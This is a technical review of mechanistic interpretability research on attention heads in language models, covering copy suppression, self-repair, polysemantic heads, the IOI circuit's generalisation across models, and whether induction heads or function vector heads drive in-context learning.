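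This result strongly supports the third step, suppression, but gives weaker support to the account of attention, because the ablation keeps the head's real attention on the surviving tokens and so does not test whether that attention could be predicted. In a separate experiment, McDougall and colleagues recalculated each token's attention score using only the part of the stream that predicts that token, and left the OV circuit unchanged. This preserved only 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised it to 61%.

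Head 10.7 scored highest at 76.9%, but the same kind of ablation also preserved more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers. The figure also depends on the measure used. It is 82% for the head's net effect on the model's loss, but 45% for the absolute size of the change in loss, where gains and losses cannot cancel.

Some of the missing effect is probably copy suppression that the ablation removes because it is too strict. It removes much of the suppression of "prison" when the head attends to "prisons", and any suppression of tokens that the model only weakly expected. The rest may come from a different function. McDougall and colleagues conclude from the 61% result that the head has other important functions. But in 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head attended most to a capitalized word, and they interpret these cases as copy suppression that their test missed.

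The guess about hedging concerns why the head exists, so these findings don't refute it. Head 10.7 does reduce the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that such heads may form to correct naive copying by earlier layers. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found an order of events that fits this second idea. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name in IOI sentences. At that point, in a 160-million-parameter model, heads that copy the repeated name are already active, but the head that later suppresses it puts less than 1% of its attention on that name. However, that head lowers the score of the incorrect name, so it may have a different history from head 10.7.

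### Self-repair and backup heads

Copy suppression can make other heads look less important than they are. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to Mary's logit and head 10.7 responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the name mover removes the 3, but it also removes the prediction that head 10.7 was suppressing, so the subtraction stops and the logit falls by only 2. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

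Backup heads can almost completely hide the effect of removing other heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. This ablation alone would make the name movers seem to matter little.

McDougall and colleagues worked out how much each later head contributes to self-repair when the name movers are ablated:

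share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

Here x is a head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, y is its contribution afterwards, and the sum covers all later heads. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the repair. Their preference for attending to Mary over John almost disappeared when they received name mover outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, which links their share of the repair to copy suppression.

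Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to "Mary" when a name mover copies the name. When the name mover is removed, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it themselves. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary" had little effect on most backup heads, so those heads must respond to some other signal.

Self-repair also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

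Part of this repair comes from the final normalization rather than from any backup component. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They recommend either holding the normalization fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most. They are not very worried about circuit searches, which only need to classify heads as important or unimportant, but borderline heads could be misclassified.

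Backups that are inactive in normal runs are harder to find. Gong and colleagues proved that such a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score built from these measurements in the intact model can distinguish the two. They instead ablated each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranked heads by how much larger the effect was with the name movers removed. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The method requires knowing the primary heads first.

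The 39% is specific to one task in one model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the OV and QK tests to find copy-suppression heads in larger Pythia models. They ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove 0.5 from the logit difference. Reduced suppression offset about 73% of the loss in a model with 410 million parameters, compared with about 10% in a model with 12 billion. The smaller model had more suppression to reduce, 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. After all forms of repair, its output was slightly better than normal, while the larger model still lost 0.38 of the 0.5.

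### Several functions in one head

The OV calculation takes little enough compute to run on every head in a model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, ran it in six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs, such as France and Paris, for which the second token is among those the head would promote most when it attends to the first. For most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, these scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with what the heads wrote when they attended only to the word in question. Letting the heads attend to the rest of the prompt sometimes weakened the correlation, which fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for the relation between a word and its last letter.

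Ablation supported the labels. Removing the highest-scoring country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B cut its accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. The method also found GPT-2 small's name movers and 25 heads with similar weights that earlier studies had not identified. Researchers can read what a head can do from its weights, but they have to intervene on the model to learn whether it relies on that head for a given task.

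Elhelo and Geva found additional functions in every previously labelled head that they checked. Their bar was low, since a head counted as implementing a relation if it did so for 15% of the pairs, but the result suggests that a whole head is often too large a unit for one label. Singular value decomposition, the factorisation behind the channels of head 9.6, offers a smaller one. It rewrites the QK circuit's score for a pair of positions as a sum:

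score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d is the stream at the current position, and x_s is the stream at the position the head might attend to. Each term pairs a direction uₖ in x_d with a direction vₖ in x_s, and σₖ sets the strength of that pairing. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traced signals in the IOI task by keeping the few terms that supply most of a score and treating the rest as noise.

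Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also recorded which earlier component writes along each direction, and removed these contributions until the head stopped attending. Most of the signals they found used a single direction. They also found that name mover 9.9 copies a name in both name orders, but different signals cause it to attend to that name. When the right name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, but when it comes first, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure.

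The descriptions of these signals are less well supported than the signals themselves. A language model wrote the descriptions, which passed a basic statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The directions may not be the right units either. Ahmad and colleagues kept only about 9% of them across GPT-2 small and still matched the full model's IOI answers 77% of the time, but they acknowledge they have no formal argument that each direction is a separate function. The decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's functions are perpendicular.

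## Testing labels on wider text and in other models

The labels in the IOI circuit come mostly from one narrow family of sentences. In every prompt, exactly one name repeats, the repeated name is the wrong answer, and the word "and" joins the two people. On these prompts, a head that responds to any repeated token behaves just like a head that responds only to repeated names. The prompts also contain no digits, lists or web addresses, so a head that works mainly on those could still appear to be specific to names.

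Researchers can check a label by running the same model on other text, or by looking for the same kind of head in another model. The second check is harder to interpret because head 9.9 of one model has no natural counterpart in another, so researchers first have to decide which heads to compare.

### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues, who traced the IOI position signal to the word "and", used the same tool, sparse autoencoders, to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Many of the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary are active on one recognisable kind of text, so reading that text gives a guess at what the direction stands for. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per attention layer, on the outputs of the layer's twelve heads laid end to end. Each direction d therefore has twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

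share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / Σⱼ ‖d_j‖

For each head, they read the texts that activated the ten directions in which the head had the largest share. All ten directions were closely related in only 14 heads. The other 130, about 90%, seem to do at least two different things.

The 90% is a rough estimate. It depends on human judgement of which directions are related, and about a fifth of the directions Kissane and colleagues sampled had no clear meaning. They say they may have missed single-purpose heads whose common theme does not show in a small sample, and that ten related directions would not prove that a head has only one job.

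Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, without the autoencoder. Some of its directions involved copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and others involved the characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". They built a set of prompts for each behaviour and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets, removing 10.2 affected the loss more than removing any other head in the layer. In the IOI circuit, 10.2 is a backup name mover. Copying names and copying digits could well be the same job, but completing web addresses is harder to describe that way.

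The survey also distinguished between two induction heads, which complete A B … A with B. The main directions of head 5.1 involved longer matches, such as A B C … A B followed by C. On random tokens, its attention to the token that should come next rose from below 0.3 after a one-token match to above 0.7 after longer ones. Head 5.5's attention was already 0.7 after a one-token match. Kissane and colleagues then took long matches from real text and replaced one token so that only a one-token match remained. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The usual test for induction heads, a random passage followed by its own repeat, cannot distinguish the two because the match is always at least two tokens long from the second token of the repeat onwards.

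Successor heads turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identifies them with the OV calculation that McDougall and colleagues applied to copy suppression. The calculation was run on tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head gets "Monday" right if it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it gets more than half of the tokens right. Such heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

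There is good evidence that the label applies to other sequences as well as numbers. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read the last digit of a number from the vectors that the successor head takes as input. The decoder gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 items from other sequences, such as 2 for "February". But a head's score compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so it measures only what the head does with items from a sequence. Successor heads also complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and favour numbers greater than a number already in the text. Gould and colleagues therefore call them polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs, though picking a greater number is arguably close to counting up.

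### A label withdrawn by its author

Burton Bloom invented the Bloom filter in 1970 as a compact way to record which items belong to a set. The filter always recognises an item in the set but sometimes accepts one that is not, and these false positives become more common as it fills. With m bits, n stored items and k hash functions, which choose the bits that each item switches on, the false positive rate is about

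p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) proposed that a few early heads in GPT-2 small work like Bloom filters, testing whether the current token has appeared before. One of them was head 3.0 (L3H0), which Wang and colleagues had called a duplicate token head. Balogh gave the model contexts with increasing numbers of distinct tokens, followed by tokens that were not in the context. A new token counted as a false positive if the head's attention to the context exceeded 0.1. The false positive rate for 3.0 followed Bloom's formula with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formula fitted clearly better than four alternatives, including a straight line and a logistic curve.

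However, the contexts with more distinct tokens were also longer. Suppose a head stores nothing and gives every earlier token a weight of 1 and the current token a weight of 50. Its total attention to L earlier tokens is then L/(L + 50), which is 9% for 5 tokens, 50% for 50 and 78% for 180. This curve rises and levels off much as a filling Bloom filter's error rate does, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves of that shape. Comparing its fit with those of other formulas can't show whether length or variety causes the rise, because the two increase together in the data.

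Balogh then fixed the length at 200 tokens, padded the unused positions, and varied only the number of different tokens. Head 3.0 and three ordinary heads used for comparison all gave 100% false positives at every level, even with just five different tokens. Balogh withdrew the label and now calls 3.0 a prefix-attention head, which attends to all the preceding text whether or not the current token has appeared there.

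The new label also has problems. In another control, Balogh used 50 different tokens throughout and varied the length from 55 to 200, and the rate stayed at 100%. If length produced the original curve, it must have done so in shorter contexts. The head's attention also depends on what the text contains. In simple sentences, it put 0.277 of its attention on the first occurrence of a repeated word, compared with 0.005 on a random earlier position, and attending broadly to everything would not produce that difference. Balogh accepts that the head is somewhat sensitive to which token it processes. He ranks it only 50th among GPT-2 small's heads for attention to duplicates, whereas Wang and colleagues placed it in the top three, perhaps because they tested it on different text.

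Balogh keeps the Bloom filter label for head 1.11, where the fit has an R² of 1.0 at a fixed length. This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because the fit's two adjustable parameters had to match only two informative points. The false positive rate was 62.7% with 5 different tokens and 97.3% with 20, then 100% at the three larger sizes.

Heads 0.1 and 0.5 are more reliable detectors of repeated tokens, with at most 4% false positives even among 180 different tokens. They and head 1.11 respond to repeated nouns, verbs and adjectives as well as names. Wang and colleagues had already tested 0.1 on random tokens, so the finding is not entirely new, but Balogh also confirmed it on 761 Wikipedia passages. Mean-ablating the four original candidates raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one, so these heads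 must do more than detect repeats.

### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small usually still prefers Mary when both names repeat, which their three-step procedure cannot explain. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and their TripleIO prompts mention her a third time. The table gives mean logit differences.

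| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | (none added) |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A circuit that discards repeated names should have failed on the altered prompts, but it did better than the full model because the testing method replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. On the original prompts, the only path into the duplicate token heads that mattered started at the second "John", so the circuit includes only that path. On a DoubleIO prompt, Mary's name also repeats, but the averaging erases that signal and leaves only the signal to avoid John.

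In the full model, head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Someone who checked only whether the circuit gets the right answer would have counted the TripleIO result as a success.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit lacked only the paths from the extra mentions of Mary, ten paths per mention, and adding them brought its scores much closer to the model's. Most of the labels therefore still apply, but Nainani and colleagues rename the S-inhibition heads "inhibition heads" because these heads can act against either repeated name.

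The three-step procedure no longer holds when both names repeat, and it is still unclear how the model chooses between them. The order of the names affects the model's logit difference, which was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. Head 2.2, a previous token head, attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues think it helps to make the choice. But by their account, a stronger signal that Mary's name repeats should make the model avoid that name. Even within the original templates, the circuit varies with the order of the names. When Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two distinct groups, one for each order.

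### The same labels in larger models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tested the IOI labels in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 subnetworks. All three models rank the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of IOI prompts.

The study ranked heads by their attention. For example, a candidate name mover is a head that, from the final word, attends much more to "Mary" than to either mention of "John". The study then ablated the top five candidates for each label and compared the result with that of ablating ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. For previous token heads, it instead ablated every head above a threshold. The table shows the change in top-1 accuracy, which is the share of prompts on which the right name is the model's most likely next token, with the averages for the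 random sets in brackets.

| Attention pattern of ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |

Pythia's candidate name movers attend to the right name, but removing them does no harm. The resulting gain of 7 points is close to the normal variation between random sets of heads. The previous token heads matter far more for this task. Ablating them did not affect Pythia's accuracy on a different task, completing a range of dates with a later year, so the model does not need them for every task.

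Still, Pythia's candidate name movers evidently contribute when other heads are missing. Ablating only the S-inhibition candidates left an accuracy of about 57%. Ablating the name mover candidates as well reduced accuracy to 37.6% and the logit difference, normally 4.00, to −0.47. GPT-2 small's name movers might also fail a test that ablates them alone, since backup heads make up for most of their loss.

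The study concludes that the three models solve the task in different ways. Its numbers also fit the weaker conclusion that the models have similar stages but differ in which ones have backups. GPT-2 small's circuit also contains previous token heads at an early stage.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the metric. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates hardly changed its top-1 accuracy but cut its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. On about 41% of prompts, OLMoE's most likely next token is not a name, so top-1 accuracy doesn't only measure the choice between Mary and John.

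Choosing heads by their attention pattern can even pick out heads that lower the model's accuracy. In another task, the model reads where two people live and then has to name one person's city. Ablating Pythia's top five candidate heads for this task raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the correct city.

Labels seem to carry over better within a model family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that name movers, copy suppression heads and successor heads appear at similar points in training across Pythia models of different sizes. The algorithm often stays stable while the individual heads change. A head's number doesn't indicate its role in another model. Haklay and colleagues list head 10.7 in Pythia-160M as a name mover, but head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses names.

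The task does not require GPT-2 small's chain of heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer, two-head model that solves a symbolic version of IOI perfectly. Heads in the same layer cannot use one another's output, so this model cannot pass a signal from a duplicate token head through an S-inhibition head to a name mover.

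### Why GPT-2 small appears to fail

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the IOI task. The model's top-1 accuracy was 13%, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one on 57% of prompts, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% for the same preference. They never required the right name to be the most likely token, so the stricter measure might explain the 13%, but it cannot explain the gap between 57% and 99.3%.

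The most likely explanation is that the study tested a different model. The model is listed in the results table as "GPT-2 124M", with no indication of whose weights were used. In the companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu uses that name for a network that has GPT-2 small's architecture but was trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 small on other data, so the two networks have different weights. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 are among the five main induction heads in Xu's network, but they are S-inhibition heads in OpenAI's model.

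Models with the same architecture and training data can use different heads for the same function. Xu trained a small model six times to recall a code word from earlier in a text, changing only the random seed. In one run, ablating four first-layer heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating the heads identified in another run left it at 84%.

Other results support Wang and colleagues' figure. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names on 640 of 60,000 prompts (1.1%). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other token. Software can also make the model appear to fail. Balogh found that the code that runs PyTorch, a machine learning library, on Apple's graphics chips changed GPT-2 small's IOI logit difference from 3.36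 to −0.99 without any error message.

### Narrower, wider, split or replaced

New evidence can narrow, widen, split or replace a label, and the earlier evidence holds up better in some of these cases than in others. Narrowing adds a condition. For example, head 5.1 is still an induction head, but it usually doesn't act after a one-token match. Widening removes a condition, as with the S-inhibition heads, which acted against the subject in the original prompts only because the subject was the repeated name. Copy suppression widened "negative name mover" in a similar way.

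Splitting a label keeps it true on the prompts used to find it but makes it less useful elsewhere. Researchers can no longer infer from head 10.2 being active that the model is copying a name, and removing the head to change how the model handles names may also damage its handling of web addresses. Results from another model do not revise the original label in these ways. If OLMo uses its heads differently, the name movers in GPT-2 small still copy names, but the label applies to fewer models.

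Replacing an explanation is the most serious revision, because the old one was wrong even for the data that suggested it. Testing on wider text would not have exposed the mistake about head 3.0, because the head still attended about 15 times as strongly to repeated tokens in Wikipedia passages. Balogh found the mistake by separating length from variety, which had risen together in the first experiment.

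## Induction heads and the explanation of in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that induction heads, which are attention heads that continue the sequence A B … A with B, might account for most of it. Later experiments have mostly supported this description of the heads but have considerably narrowed the range of in-context learning they explain.

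### The two-head mechanism

Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text, followed later by another "Mrs", and each word is one token for simplicity. Predicting "Dursley" takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity, so the position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's QK circuit matches the current token to this information, so the head attends to "Dursley". Its OV circuit then raises the logit of "Dursley".

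A standard one-layer model cannot do this because the second head needs the first one's output. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model without MLP layers. Researchers have since tested their explanation in this kind of model by randomizing everything that should not matter if the explanation is correct.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after the first "Mrs". Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour, so researchers can identify an induction head without knowing which algorithm it uses.

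### From copying to in-context learning

Reading a mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens followed by its repeat. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and must raise that token's logit. This definition left open whether such heads also do anything more general.

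"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A large drop means the model benefits from the extra context. Many researchers instead used the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples, but the paper treated the loss difference as more general.

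"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models and offered six arguments. The table gives the paper's ratings of how well each argument supports two claims about large models, that induction heads do some of the in-context learning and that they do most of it.

| Argument | Main evidence | Some | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which the loss difference rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4 | Medium | Medium |
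| Changed architecture | Mixing the previous token's key into each key lets a one-layer model develop in-context learning, and deeper models develop it earlier | Weak | Weak |
| Ablation | Removing induction heads from small attention-only models removes almost all of the loss difference | No data | No data |
| Examples | Some heads that copy random tokens also translate or match abstract patterns | Plausible | Plausible |
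| Mechanism | Finding an earlier match and copying what followed should help prediction | Medium | No rating |
| Extrapolation | Small and large models look alike on the other measurements | Analogy | Analogy |

Ablation, the strongest evidence, was therefore missing for large models. Overall, Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in these models as medium and only correlational. They also suggested that models might learn to combine heads across layers during this stretch of training, which would let induction heads and other multi-head mechanisms form together. In-context learning would then improve as induction heads formed, even if the other mechanisms produced most of it.

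One head in a 13-billion-parameter model was given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The head also copies random tokens, so it meets the definition of an induction head, but that does not show that copying explains how it recognises the categories. Another head, which matched words between English, French and German, had a copying score of 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally.

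### Function vector heads

Literal copying cannot complete "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" because "dirty" does not appear in the prompt. Todd and colleagues (2024) identified a few heads and added together their average outputs on such prompts. The sum, which they called a function vector, makes a model produce antonyms even without examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that supply function vectors with induction heads. They used 45 tasks and 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A head's induction score is its average attention, on repeated random tokens, to the token that came next the first time. For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, and then patched in the head's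 average output from intact prompts:

function vector score = P(right answer, with patch) − P(right answer, without patch)

The two labels rest on different kinds of evidence. The induction score measures an attention pattern, while the function vector score measures a causal effect, as a patching sweep does.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score. But the scores were correlated. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads can also remove function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore excluded the top 2% of heads by function vector score when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

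They tested the ablations on 19 tasks that they had not used to calculate function vector scores. In models above one billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing the remaining function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because their score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers and the induction score does not. Excluding the shared heads also leaves open which of their two behaviours matters. Still, if ordinary induction heads did most of the few-shot learning, removing up to a fifth of a model's heads in order of induction score should have hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, unless other heads compensated.

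### Why the earlier evidence pointed to induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. When they used the loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models got larger. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a model that copies well will predict later tokens better even if it cannot learn a new task from examples.

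The correlation between the two scores also confounded earlier ablation studies, which removed induction heads without separating out those that carry function vectors. Model size was a third factor, because much of the early work used small models, and in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the measure by changing how a model was trained. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same context, such as the second "Dursley" in a text that repeats "Mrs Dursley". These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data, and ignoring them removed much of the incentive to copy. After 5,000 steps, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 13.3%,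 compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%, so the reduced training signal alone did not cause the drop.

The loss difference, the usual measure of in-context learning, got worse as this model trained. Yet the model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. The two models also had similar loss differences at positions where copying could not supply the right token. This is strong evidence that the loss difference mainly measures copying.

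### How heads change during training

Induction heads may still help function vector heads to form. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No heads changed in the opposite direction.

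They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, the heads might do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. They argue against this second idea by pointing out that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable harm. But they excluded only the top 2% of induction heads, so some of the remaining heads may still have done some induction.

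Tracking scores cannot show whether the earlier stage was necessary, but the training experiment by Şahin and colleagues provides direct evidence. Their model never suddenly developed many strong induction heads, yet function vector heads still formed and mattered for few-shot tasks. Only one head reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. So the sudden change is not a prerequisite, but weaker induction may still have helped. The main comparison used a single random seed, and both models did poorly on some tasks, such as translation.

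### What induction heads still explain

The case for induction heads remains strong for tasks that involve matching patterns or recalling things in order. Crosbie and Shutova (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, 2024) ablated a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of random guessing, and on language tasks the models lost most of the benefit of examples. Yin and Steinhardt cite this study as one that did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so some of the drop in performance may come from lost function vectors.

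Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, followed by one word from the middle of the list. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, this probability fell from 4.3% with one induction head ablated to 1.4% with 100 ablated. Ablating random heads usually raised it. Ablating induction heads also made Llama and Qwen worse at repeating a list of letters in order than ablating random heads did.

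Strengthening a model's induction heads does not necessarily improve its few-shot learning. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added repeated random sequences to the training data of models with up to one billion parameters. This reliably strengthened induction heads but did not consistently improve few-shot results. Ablating the top induction heads still hurt performance more than ablating random heads, and the relative drop was largest in models trained only on natural text. The added sequences produced more heads that looked like induction heads, but the models depended on them less.

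How a model is trained can also change how much its few-shot learning depends on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion experiment on three models based on a three-billion-parameter design. One was standard, one was grown deeper by duplicating layers during training, and one was looped, applying the same block of layers twice. In all three, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning and induction heads mattered more for the loss difference. But when enough heads were removed, losing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in its original four layers.

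Even when an induction head is important, it may depend on other heads to find the right match. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied sequences in which the token that follows a given token depends on a hidden context. Removing heads whose activations encoded that context made the induction heads attend to the right token less often and lowered the model's accuracy.

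### Copying meanings and functions

Some heads copy whole words or their meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced the first. If "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", a head that promotes "ax" before the model has produced "w" is probably copying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads, and the ordinary kind token induction heads.

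In Llama-2-7b, ablating token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 of these heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Ablating concept induction heads damaged translation but not literal copying. The two effects were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b.

Feucht and colleagues then used patching to distinguish concept induction heads from function vector heads. They took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function vector heads instead, the output language changed, but the model still translated the second prompt's word. One head can have both of these distinct roles. In the two Llama models,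 the top concept induction head was also the top function vector head.

A circuit structured like the induction circuit can also carry an operation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3". Each of the heads it identified writes part of a "+1" function at the equals sign, and together they raise the answer by one. This mechanism has a structure like induction but transmits a function, as function vectors do, so the induction-head and function-vector accounts may overlap more than treating them as rivals suggests.

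### What a function vector represents

The function vector for a concept such as "antonym" also contains a great deal of information about the format of the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested function vectors for seven concepts in Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. They presented each concept as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular.

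To find a more general representation, they compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts and selected the heads whose outputs were similar when the prompts shared a concept, even if the format differed. The sum of these heads' outputs is a concept vector. The two methods selected largely different heads. In each model, their top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

Opiełka and colleagues then added each kind of vector to prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French. For the word "salty", a function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. A function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which comes first in a multiple-choice answer. A concept vector from the same prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points.

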